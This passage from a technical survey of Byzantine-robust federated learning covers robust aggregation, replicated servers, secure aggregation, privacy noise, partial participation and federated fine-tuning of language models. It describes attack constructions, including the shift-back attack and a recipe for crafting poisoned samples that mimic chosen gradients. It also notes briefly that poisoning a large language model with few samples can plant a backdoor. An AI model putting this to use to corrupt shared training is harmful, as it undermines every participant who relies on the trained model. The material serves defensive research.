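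If at least half the terminals are adversaries, they can imitate a reliable group whose best model is slightly different, and the server can tell which group is genuine only by using its trusted samples. Even if those samples are perfectly representative, a server with N of them cannot distinguish two models that are closer together than about 1/√N. For a model with few parameters, it could reach a similar accuracy by training on those samples alone. The terminals are more useful for a large model, because a few hundred samples are too few to train a million parameters but may be enough to choose between a handful of finished models.

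### Keeping a list of models

Liu and colleagues leave that choice to the terminals. Their method comes from list-decodable learning, which aims to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. In the symmetric example, no single model can serve both groups of five terminals, but a list containing 2 and 12 can. The server holds no data and keeps q models. Each round has five steps.

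1. The server picks one model from the list and one terminal at random, and sends the model to the terminal.
2. The terminal trains the model on its own data and uploads the change. An adversary uploads anything.
3. The server adds the changed model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
4. It sends the whole list to all terminals, and each votes for one model. Reliable terminals vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
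5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

A model with more than 1/(q + 1) of the votes cannot come last. So if all reliable terminals, a share γ of the total, vote for the same model, it stays on the list whenever q + 1 > 1/γ. A list of two models is enough if 60 per cent of terminals are adversaries, five if 80 per cent are, and one if reliable terminals are in the majority.

Validation errors split the terminals' vote. The proof requires p^{q+1} > 1/((q + 1)γ), where p is the probability that a terminal estimates a given model's loss accurately enough. For γ = 0.4, p must exceed 0.94 with two models but only 0.87 with four, so a list longer than the minimum is safer.

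Progress is slow, because a round is certain to help only if the server happens to pick both the best model and a reliable terminal. The probability of this is γ/q, or one in five for two models and 60 per cent adversaries. For strongly convex losses and identically distributed data, Liu and colleagues prove that the excess loss of the best model on the list shrinks exponentially to a floor. The floor is proportional to q/γ and comes from gradient noise and validation errors. The theorem therefore guarantees that one model on the list comes close to optimality, but it cannot be used to identify that model. It also does not cover terminals with different data, which might vote for different models.

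With 35 terminals, 60 per cent of them adversaries, the best convolutional network on the final list reached between 71 and 73 per cent accuracy on FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes) under six attacks. This model was chosen by its average accuracy over all terminals. When the adversaries changed how they voted, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent under one attack. Each of the four baselines fell to 5 per cent or less under at least one of the six attacks, but none was designed for a majority of adversaries, and the baselines did not include FLTrust. Under random noise, a baseline that limits the length of updates reached 78 per cent, which was better than the list's best model.

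### Servers that may be adversaries

All these methods fail if the server is an adversary, since it can broadcast any model. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* replaces the single server with several copies. Its method, LiuBei, needs at least 3f + 1 servers to withstand f faulty ones and at least 2g + 1 terminals to withstand g faulty ones.

In GuanYu, an earlier method, each terminal takes the median of the models from several servers. Each round therefore needs three exchanges instead of two, and the terminal must contact a majority of the servers. In LiuBei, a terminal normally fetches a model from only one server and tests it.

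1. Every server collects the gradients from all terminals, combines them with a robust rule and updates its own copy of the model.
2. Meanwhile, each terminal applies its own last gradient to its own copy, to predict roughly what the new model should be.
3. It fetches a model from one server and computes a new gradient there.
4. The first filter divides the change in the gradient by the distance between the old model and the predicted one. The terminal rejects the model if this ratio is too high compared with those from earlier rounds.
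5. The second filter rejects the model if it is too far from the prediction.
6. If either filter rejects the model, the terminal tries the next server.

The second filter is needed because a faulty server could build a model that passes the first but is still far from the correct one. Combining all the servers' models with a robust rule would require only 2f + 1 servers. LiuBei uses f more so that it doesn't have to contact all of them in every round.

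The reliable servers' models slowly diverge, so all servers exchange models at regular intervals. Each server combines the models coordinate by coordinate, averaging the values closest to the median. Each terminal then fetches the results from all servers and combines them in the same way.

LiuBei combines gradients by using the subset search that Blanchard and colleagues rejected as too slow in 2017 and averaging the uploads it selects. With 20 terminals, eight of them adversaries, there are 125,970 subsets to search. This is still feasible, but the number grows very quickly as the number of terminals increases.

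In tests with 20 terminals and four servers, LiuBei was about 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training and took about 24 per cent longer to converge. It processed about 70 per cent more updates per second than GuanYu. When one of the four servers was faulty and sent reversed, random, partly erased or slightly enlarged models, at least one of the two filters rejected every faulty model. These behaviours were fixed in advance, so the tests do not show how well the filters would work against a server that designed its models to pass them. Faulty terminals did more damage. When eight of the 20 used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy fell from 67 to about 40 per cent.

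The guarantee assumes identically distributed data and, like those for the underlying robust rules, ensures convergence only to a region around a local minimum. Replication removes the need to trust any one server, but it does not bring the trained model closer to the best possible model. Each terminal must also send its gradient to every server. This is acceptable on a computing cluster's fast network but a heavy load for phones, and it lets more machines read each upload.

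### Fed-MS and servers at the edge of the network

In *Fed-MS*, Qi, Ma and colleagues consider servers placed outdoors near the terminals, where attackers can reach them more easily. They describe their work as the first on Byzantine servers, although GuanYu and LiuBei came five years earlier.

To save communication, each terminal uploads its model to only one randomly chosen server. Each server averages the models it receives and sends the average to all terminals. Each terminal thus downloads a model from every server, takes their coordinate-wise trimmed mean and trains from the result. Qi and colleagues assume that all terminals are reliable, so Fed-MS offers no protection against adversaries among them.

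In the main test, 50 terminals trained on CIFAR-10 with ten servers, two of which were adversaries. When the terminals trimmed 20 per cent from each end, accuracy reached 73 to 76 per cent after 60 epochs. Undefended training stayed at 20 per cent or less under two of the four attacks. Trimming only 10 per cent did just as badly under those two attacks, so the terminals need to know how many servers are faulty.

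Qi and colleagues state that, for strongly convex losses, the excess loss falls to zero in proportion to 1/T. Their proof splits the squared distance to the best model into two squares and leaves out the cross term. Leaving it out is valid when the errors average to zero, but the trimmed mean is biased under attack.

Suppose, for example, that the 50 terminals have losses ½(w−c)² with different centres c, whose standard deviation is 1. Each server averages only about five terminals, so the honest servers' models differ. If two servers always send a huge number, every terminal discards those two and the two lowest honest models, and the average of the remaining six is too high in every round. Smaller steps reduce this error but slow training in the same proportion, so the model still settles about 0.2 above the best one. Fed-MS thus limits the damage from faulty servers but does not generally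 reach the best model.

### Robust rules and secure aggregation

An honest server may still try to learn about the terminals' data from their uploads, which can reveal a good deal. Secure aggregation hides each upload with masks that cancel when the server adds the uploads. Suppose three terminals want to upload 3, 5 and 4. The first two agree on a secret number, 70, which the first adds to its value and the second subtracts. The other pairs do the same with their own numbers. The server receives only the masked values, which still add up to 12. In practice, the terminals use random vectors and calculate modulo a large prime, so a masked upload could stand for any value.

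This protection removes the information that Krum, the medians and the filters depend on. If the server sees only a sum, one adversary can again set that sum to any value.

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) resolves the conflict by having the terminals compute the distances between uploads without seeing the uploads themselves. Its method, BREA, uses secret sharing, which splits a number into shares so that any T or fewer shares reveal nothing about it. The number is the value of a random polynomial of degree T at zero, and each share is the polynomial's value at another point.

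1. Each terminal rounds its update to integers, at random in such a way that the rounding errors average to zero.
2. It sends one share of the update to every other terminal, with a proof that the shares fit together.
3. Each terminal computes the squared distances between the shares it holds and sends them to the server.
4. The server reconstructs the true distances and selects m updates with a rule of the same kind as Multi-Krum.
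5. The terminals add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server reconstructs only the sum.

With N terminals, of which A are adversaries and D may drop out, the method requires

$$N \ge 2A+1+\max\{m+2,\; D+2T\}$$

The first term in the braces is the condition for Multi-Krum. The second comes from the reconstruction. Squaring doubles the degree of the polynomial to 2T, so the server needs 2T + 1 correct values, plus two for every false value and one for every terminal that drops out. With 40 terminals and 12 adversaries, as in the experiments, the server can select at most 13 updates. The protocol can allow for five dropouts and keep updates private even if any five terminals collude with the server.

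In those experiments the model was about as accurate as with ordinary federated learning. But BREA has the same limits as other distance-based rules, including that they can miss large errors hidden in high-dimensional noise, and its convergence proof covers only identically distributed data. Each of the 40 terminals also has to send 39 vectors as long as the model and compute hundreds of distances, and total communication and each terminal's computation grow with the square of the number of terminals.

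The server still learns the sum and every pairwise distance. For a model with one parameter, these would determine all the selected uploads up to a mirror image. With a million parameters and 40 terminals, they reveal much less, but they show which terminals have similar updates, and so perhaps similar data.

ByzSecAgg, a later method by Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, reduces communication. It cuts each update into pieces and hides several pieces in one polynomial, so each share is shorter than the update. Distances cannot be computed directly from such shares, so each terminal shares its update a second time in a different arrangement. The server still learns the distances.

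### A median from repeated secure sums

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui avoid distances between terminals in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022). They compute an approximate geometric median by Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces a trial point y with a weighted average:

$$y \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i g_i/\|y-g_i\|}{\sum_i 1/\|y-g_i\|}$$

The numerator and the denominator are both sums, so secure aggregation can compute them. The server broadcasts y, each terminal computes its own weight, and the server receives only the totals. For the seven uploads 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 10 and 10, the plain average is 3.58. Three steps bring it to 2.26, 1.57 and 1.29, while the exact median is 1.1. Each step needs another secure sum, so the server receives a few weighted sums instead of one. Three steps require about three times the communication of plain averaging, which is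 far less than BREA requires for a large network.

However, the server cannot check the weights, so an adversary that reports a false weight can make the masked totals anything it wants, just as it can with a plain sum. The method therefore protects against terminals that train on bad data or start from a bad update but then carry out the algorithm correctly. It does not protect against Byzantine adversaries as defined here, and guarantees neither convergence nor optimality when they are present.

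### What privacy noise costs

Secure aggregation hides the individual uploads, but the sum and the final model can still reveal something about a person in the data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding noise. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if changing one sample changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowed failure probability. A smaller ε means more privacy.

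If a terminal does not trust the server, it has to add the noise before it uploads. It shortens each sample's gradient to a length of at most 1, averages the gradients over a mini-batch, and adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate. For a mini-batch of 100 samples, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of 0.19. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise vector then has a length of about 19, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1.

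For ten terminals, two of them adversaries, Krum's theorem requires the gradient to be six times as long as the noise. Even for a single round, the terminals would need mini-batches of more than 11,600 samples to meet this condition, or 116,000 for a model with a million parameters. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* concludes that convergence results based on the 2017 definition of resilience generally become invalid when terminals add noise for differential privacy. It gives a weaker guarantee of approximate convergence, which careful tuning can improve.

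Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues established how small the error can be in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023). Apart from constants and logarithms, and with m samples on each terminal, the smallest possible error is

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

The first term is the error that privacy adds without adversaries, and the last is the error that adversaries add when terminals hold different data. The middle term arises because adversaries can hide in the privacy noise. It does not shrink as the network grows if the share of adversaries stays the same. It is smaller than the first term whenever the model has more parameters than the network has adversaries, so combining privacy and robustness need not add much more error than privacy alone.

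Ordinary robust rules do not achieve this smaller error. Their squared error is proportional to the total noise over all coordinates, which gives a term of order (f/n)·d/(ε²m²), or f times the error that privacy alone causes. Allouah and colleagues reach the smaller error with a rule that examines every group of n − f uploads and averages the group whose greatest variation in any one direction is smallest. This rule examines as many groups as the subset search of 2017, so it is also impractical for large networks.

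## 2019 to 2026: occasional participation, local training and realistic adversaries

In the standard round, every terminal takes part and uploads one gradient. In federated learning on phones, the server instead picks a small random group for each round, because a network may have millions of phones, many of them offline or low on battery at any given moment. Each phone in the group takes many gradient steps on its own data and then uploads the total change to its model. This procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) analyse FedRo, which is FedAvg with a robust rule in place of the average. They point out that most earlier work assumed full participation and a single local step.

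### Adversaries can win a single round

A robust rule works only if adversaries send fewer than half of the uploads it receives. When the server draws terminals at random, the adversaries' share changes from round to round.

If 10 of 100 terminals are adversaries and the server draws 10 terminals per round, it draws one adversary on average and five or more in only 0.067 per cent of rounds. But over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one round with five or more is 49 per cent. One such round can ruin the model, because the adversaries then control the aggregation rule's output.

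The table gives the chance that adversaries make up at least half of the sample at least once in 1,000 rounds, when a tenth of all terminals are adversaries.

| Terminals drawn per round | Network of 100 | Very large network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 81% |
| 11 | 6.5% | 26% |
| 15 | 0.14% | 3.3% |
| 21 | 0 | 0.14% |

Drawing an eleventh terminal helps a lot because the adversaries then need six places instead of five to fill at least half the sample. With 21 places, the ten adversaries in the small network can never fill half. A very large network has more adversaries than places in the sample, so some risk always remains.

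### How many terminals to draw

Allouah and colleagues derive a condition that keeps this risk low. The server draws n′ terminals per round and sets its rule to tolerate f′ adversaries among them. With probability at least p, none of the T rounds has more than f′ adversaries if f/n < f′/n′ < ½ and

$$n' \ \ge\ \min\left\{n,\ \frac{\ln\frac{T}{1-p}}{D\left(\frac{f'}{n'},\frac{f}{n}\right)}\right\},\qquad D(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

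The function D measures how far apart two shares are. If the server draws ten terminals and tolerates four adversaries among them, and the true share of adversaries is 0.1, D is 0.31. For 1,000 rounds and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 37, so a sample of ten is too small.

Allouah and colleagues calculate two sample sizes from this condition. At the smaller one, some f′ below half the sample satisfies the condition, so training has a guarantee. At the larger one, the lasting error that adversaries cause is of the same order as if every terminal took part, so drawing more terminals does not improve that order. The table gives both sizes for 500 rounds and p = 0.99. If a sample size exceeds the number of terminals in the network, the server uses every terminal.

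| Share of adversaries | Smallest sample with a guarantee | Sample for an error of the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

When adversaries are rare, a small sample is safe but inefficient. A sample of ten terminals from a network with 1 per cent adversaries will sometimes include two or three, so the aggregation rule must tolerate 20 to 30 per cent.

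Using the smallest sample can greatly reduce accuracy. In one experiment, 15 of 150 terminals were adversaries, and the server drew 26 terminals per round and tolerated 11 adversaries among them. The smallest possible robustness coefficient, f/(n − 2f), is then 11/4 = 2.75, compared with 15/120 = 0.125 when every terminal takes part. The worst-case squared error of a single aggregation, relative to the variance of the reliable uploads, is therefore at least 22 times as large.

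The formula also overestimates how many terminals each round needs. For 1,000 rounds and 10 per cent adversaries it gives 28, but an exact calculation for a very large network shows that 19 are enough to keep adversaries below half of every sample with 99 per cent probability. Allouah and colleagues found a similar margin when they trained a convolutional network on the FEMNIST handwritten characters with 30 adversaries among 150 terminals. FedRo failed with fewer than 30 terminals per round, while the formula gives 57. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the formula overestimates by at most a constant factor.

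All these numbers are for terminals that are equally likely to take part. Real phones are available only some of the time, while an attacker can keep its devices permanently available. If each of 90 reliable phones is available a fifth of the time and ten adversaries are always available, about 28 terminals are available at once and 36 per cent of them are adversaries. If the server draws ten of these 28 at random, adversaries take at least half the places in 22 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.067 per cent when all 100 terminals are equally likely to be drawn.

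### Limiting the damage of a lost round

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, wanted a guarantee that holds even if adversaries are the majority of the sampled terminals in some rounds. In their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient. An ordinary round has four steps.

1. The server draws a small group of terminals and sends them what they need to compute the new model.
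2. Each reliable terminal computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, using the same random samples, and uploads the difference.
3. The server shortens every upload that is longer than α times the distance the model has just moved.
4. It combines the uploads with a robust rule and adds the result to g.

With a small probability p, the server instead draws a larger group of terminals. Each uploads a full gradient, computed from all its samples, and the server combines these gradients into a new g.

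The limit in step 3 relies on the smoothness of the loss. If the gradient changes by at most L for each unit that the model moves, an honest difference is at most L times the distance moved. One of the theorems sets α = 2L. The server then never shortens an honest upload unless the terminals also compress their uploads to save bandwidth. The limit shrinks as the model slows down. If L = 1 and the model has just moved by 0.1, no upload can be longer than 0.2. Even if adversaries fill the whole sample, they can shift g by at most 0.2 under a rule whose output is never longer than its longest input.

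The method still needs a reliable majority in its larger rounds, because the server does not shorten the full gradients. If there are ten adversaries and the rule tolerates adversaries as one third of the terminals, a larger round needs at least 30 terminals. An error that adversaries introduce in an ordinary round also stays in g until the next larger round.

These features weaken the guarantee. For non-convex losses, the bound on the squared gradient includes a term proportional to G²/p, where G² limits the differences between reliable terminals' gradients. This term does not shrink with more training rounds. Allouah and colleagues object that p must be of order 1/m, where m is the number of samples on each terminal, to keep the computation comparable with ordinary training. With 1,000 samples, the term could then be about 1,000 times as large as necessary. The theorem also requires a small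 step size, which must be less than 1/(1,800L) with p = 0.01, one terminal per ordinary round, 10 per cent adversaries and no compression.

If all terminals have the same data, G is zero and so is the lasting error. Malinovsky and colleagues tested this case with logistic regression on 15 reliable terminals and five adversaries, each holding the whole dataset. The server sampled four terminals per round. They also designed an attack for the experiment, called shift-back, in which the adversaries follow the protocol until they have a majority in the sample, then send a vector that returns the model to its starting point.

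Three or more of the four sampled terminals are adversaries in only 3.2 per cent of rounds. Without clipping, these rounds were enough to keep the model near its starting point. Clipping allowed the model to converge to the exact solution, with less total computation than when all terminals took part in every round.

Malinovsky and colleagues also suggest adding clipping to other robust methods. The server clips the difference between each upload and the previous round's aggregate before applying its usual rule. They offer no proof for this version. In tests on MNIST with data that differed across terminals and five adversaries among 20 terminals, none of the robust rules tested withstood the shift-back attack without clipping, and clipping did not reduce performance under three older attacks. None of the attacks was designed to exploit clipping.

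### Many steps before each upload

In FedRo, each sampled terminal takes K gradient steps of size γ_c, each based on a random data sample, and then uploads the difference between its final model and the one it received. This uses much less bandwidth than uploading after every step.

Averaging a reliable terminal's gradients over K steps reduces the variance of their noise from σ² to about σ²/K, which makes it harder for adversaries to disguise their updates as noise. But each terminal also drifts towards the best model for its own data.

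For example, let two reliable terminals have the losses ½w² and 2(w−1)². Their average is lowest at w = 0.8. If both terminals take one exact gradient step of size 0.1 per round and the server averages the changes, training settles at 0.8. With ten steps per round it settles at 0.60, and with very many steps at 0.5, halfway between the two terminals' minima. The second terminal's loss is steeper and should count for more, but that terminal nearly reaches its own minimum after a few steps and then hardly moves. If the step size is reduced to 0.01, training with ten steps per round settles at 0.78.

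Allouah and colleagues therefore require γ_c to be at most 1/(16LK). The K steps together move the model about as far as a single step of size 1/(16L), so the drift stays small. A terminal makes no more progress per round than it would with that single step, but its upload is more accurate, much as if it had used a mini-batch K times as large.

Their bound on the average squared gradient has several terms that vanish with more rounds or smaller steps, and one that does not:

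$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right)$$

Going from one local step to ten reduces this term by 13 per cent if σ² and G² are equal, and by 85 per cent if σ² is 100 times G². Local steps therefore help most when gradients are noisy, but they cannot remove the error caused by differences between terminals' data. The factor of 165 makes the bound too loose to predict the error in a real run.

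In Data and Diggavi's 2021 analysis, by contrast, the lasting error grew with K even without adversaries. Allouah and colleagues tested between 5 and 35 local steps on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with four kinds of attack, and reduced the step size in proportion to 1/K. More local steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

Momentum, which reduces noise by averaging a terminal's gradients over many rounds, is less useful when terminals seldom take part. If the server draws ten of 10,000 terminals per round, each terminal takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, and its earlier gradients were computed on a model that has since changed a great deal. FedRo therefore uses no gradients from earlier rounds, and part of its lasting error comes from gradient noise. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any method can remove that part of the error in this setting.

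### What a real attacker can change

The guarantees so far allow an adversary to upload any vector. In a 2019 preprint, Pillutla and colleagues, who compute a geometric median through repeated secure sums, distinguish several weaker attackers:

- In static data poisoning, the attacker alters the data on its devices before training and then follows the protocol.
- In adaptive data poisoning, it reads the current model in each round and alters the data accordingly, but still trains honestly on that data.
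- In update poisoning, it replaces the training program and chooses the upload freely.

They call an attacker Byzantine only if it also cheats during secure aggregation. Without secure aggregation, the Byzantine adversary of the other papers corresponds to an attacker that poisons updates.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production systems, argues against worst-case assumptions. It contends that attackers in deployed systems may control only a tiny share of devices, and only the data on those devices, so simple defences suffice.

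A small calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose every reliable terminal has the loss ½(w−2)², and the server shortens any upload longer than 10 to length 10 before averaging. The adversaries always upload −10.

| Share of adversaries | Where training settles | Excess reliable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.01 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 2.10 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 4.50 | 3.1 |

One adversary per thousand terminals does almost no harm, even though it may upload anything within the limit. The same defence fails badly when 20 per cent of terminals are adversaries. A network of millions of phones may well have as few as one adversary per thousand, unless the attacker can register large numbers of fake devices. If five hospitals train a model together, a single adversary among them is already 20 per cent.

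In a related result, Pillutla and colleagues report that their robust rule outperformed averaging when corruption was high but only matched it when corruption was low, while using three times as much communication.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues argued that robust rules can also do worse than averaging when adversaries corrupt only labels. Suppose ten terminals train a model to predict the share of positive answers to a question. Five reliable terminals have only negative answers and four have only positive ones, so the best prediction for the reliable terminals is 4/9, or 44 per cent. The tenth terminal is an adversary that can change its labels but must otherwise follow the protocol. With logistic regression, a terminal's gradient is the predicted share of positive answers minus the share in its own data.

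If the server averages the gradients, the adversary can move the final prediction only within the range of 40 to 50 per cent. If the server takes the median and the adversary labels everything negative, six of the ten terminals report no positive answers and the prediction falls towards zero. The same adversary could control the average completely if it could upload any number.

### Poisoned data that acts like a false gradient

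The main reply to this argument is that altering data can be as powerful as altering uploads. Bareilles and colleagues cite Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) and Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) as suggesting that gradient attacks and data poisoning are equivalent.

Linear regression gives a simple case. For a data sample with features x and target y, the loss ½(x·w − y)² has the gradient (x·w − y)x. An attacker that knows the current model w and wants to upload a vector u can create a single sample with

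$$x = u,\qquad y = u\cdot w - 1$$

The bracket then equals 1, so the gradient equals u. The terminal follows the training program, but the server receives the same vector that an adversary ignoring the program would have sent.

This construction requires adaptive data poisoning because w changes in every round, but static poisoning can also be harmful. Suppose eight reliable terminals each have the loss ½(w−2)², which is minimized at w = 2, and two adversaries each hold the sample x = 10, y = 70. Each adversary's gradient is then 100(w−7), and if the server averages the uploads and takes small enough steps, the model converges to w ≈ 6.81.

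The equivalence no longer holds if something restricts the data. If the training program rejects features longer than 1, the two adversaries cannot make their loss steeper than the others'. If it also rejects targets below 0 or above 5, they can move the model only between 0.6 and 2.6. The example with yes and no answers restricted the labels in the same way.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on who controls the training program on the device. If attackers can feed the program false data but cannot alter it, the program can check the data and shorten the upload. If they can replace the program, these defenses are useless, and the server must rely on how it processes the uploads. The early papers on federated learning assumed that attackers could easily reprogram a phone. That is more plausible for an attacker's own phone than for thousands of phones that belong to other people.

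Even a small share of false data can do harm. Bareilles and colleagues also cite evidence that poisoning a large language model may take a nearly constant number of samples, whatever the size of the training set. If so, the share an attacker needs shrinks as the training set grows. Such an attack may plant a backdoor, which need not raise the reliable loss.

The two sides also use different kinds of evidence. Tests with realistic attackers measure how much known attacks reduce accuracy in a particular system, and a good result may not hold for untried attacks. A worst-case theorem covers unknown attacks and accidental faults, but only up to the assumed share of adversaries, and its bound may be far above the error in practice. Filtering out unusual updates can also do harm when nobody attacks. Allouah and colleagues warn that it may discard minority perspectives.

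Researchers still test recent defences against powerful attackers. *FLAD* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, allows attackers to control their devices completely, collude and know the whole system, because the adaptive attacks it studies are strongest under those conditions. Malinovskii's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), which includes the clipping method, lists realistic Byzantine robustness as a direction for future work.

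### Software and the fine-tuning of language models

Pillutla and colleagues state that their robust aggregation rule, an approximate geometric median, is part of TensorFlow Federated, an open-source library for federated learning. An operator can therefore use it without writing new cryptography, but its inclusion is not evidence that any deployed service uses it.

Federated fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model, poses a further problem for robust rules. Participants often train low-rank adapters to save bandwidth. Each participant trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and the model adds the product BAᵀ to a large weight matrix that stays fixed. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 64, a participant uploads about 131,000 numbers instead of just over a million.

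Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *LEAN* that different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of B and the matching columns of A leaves the product unchanged. Two honest participants with identical data can therefore upload adapters that look quite different, and their average may be useless. A coordinate-wise median would have the same problem, because it would compare numbers with different roles, and Krum could measure a large distance between two equally good adapters. The server could compare the products instead, but each is as large as the original weight matrix.

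LEAN avoids combining uploads. The server keeps a library of column pairs, each with one column for B and one for A. A participant borrows a random selection of pairs, trains them on its own data and returns them for others to borrow and train. With ten participants, each with images mostly from one or two classes, LEAN reached 70 per cent accuracy on photographs of flowers. FLoRA, which averages the products of the adapters, reached 4 per cent even without adversaries.

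Hu and colleagues assume that all participants are honest so that they don't have to distinguish adversaries from honest participants with unusual data. They call the sensitivity of robust rules to such data a critical weakness. LEAN is easy to attack because the server accepts whatever a participant returns. Averaging over the library reduces each pair's influence on the final model, but a single adversary can compensate by returning a pair with very large numbers, as it can against a plain average.

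In one experiment, 25 participants trained Qwen-3 0.6B, a small language model, to predict the products of chemical reactions. Hu and colleagues divided the reaction data uniformly at random, so the experiment does not show how LEAN performs when participants hold different kinds of text.
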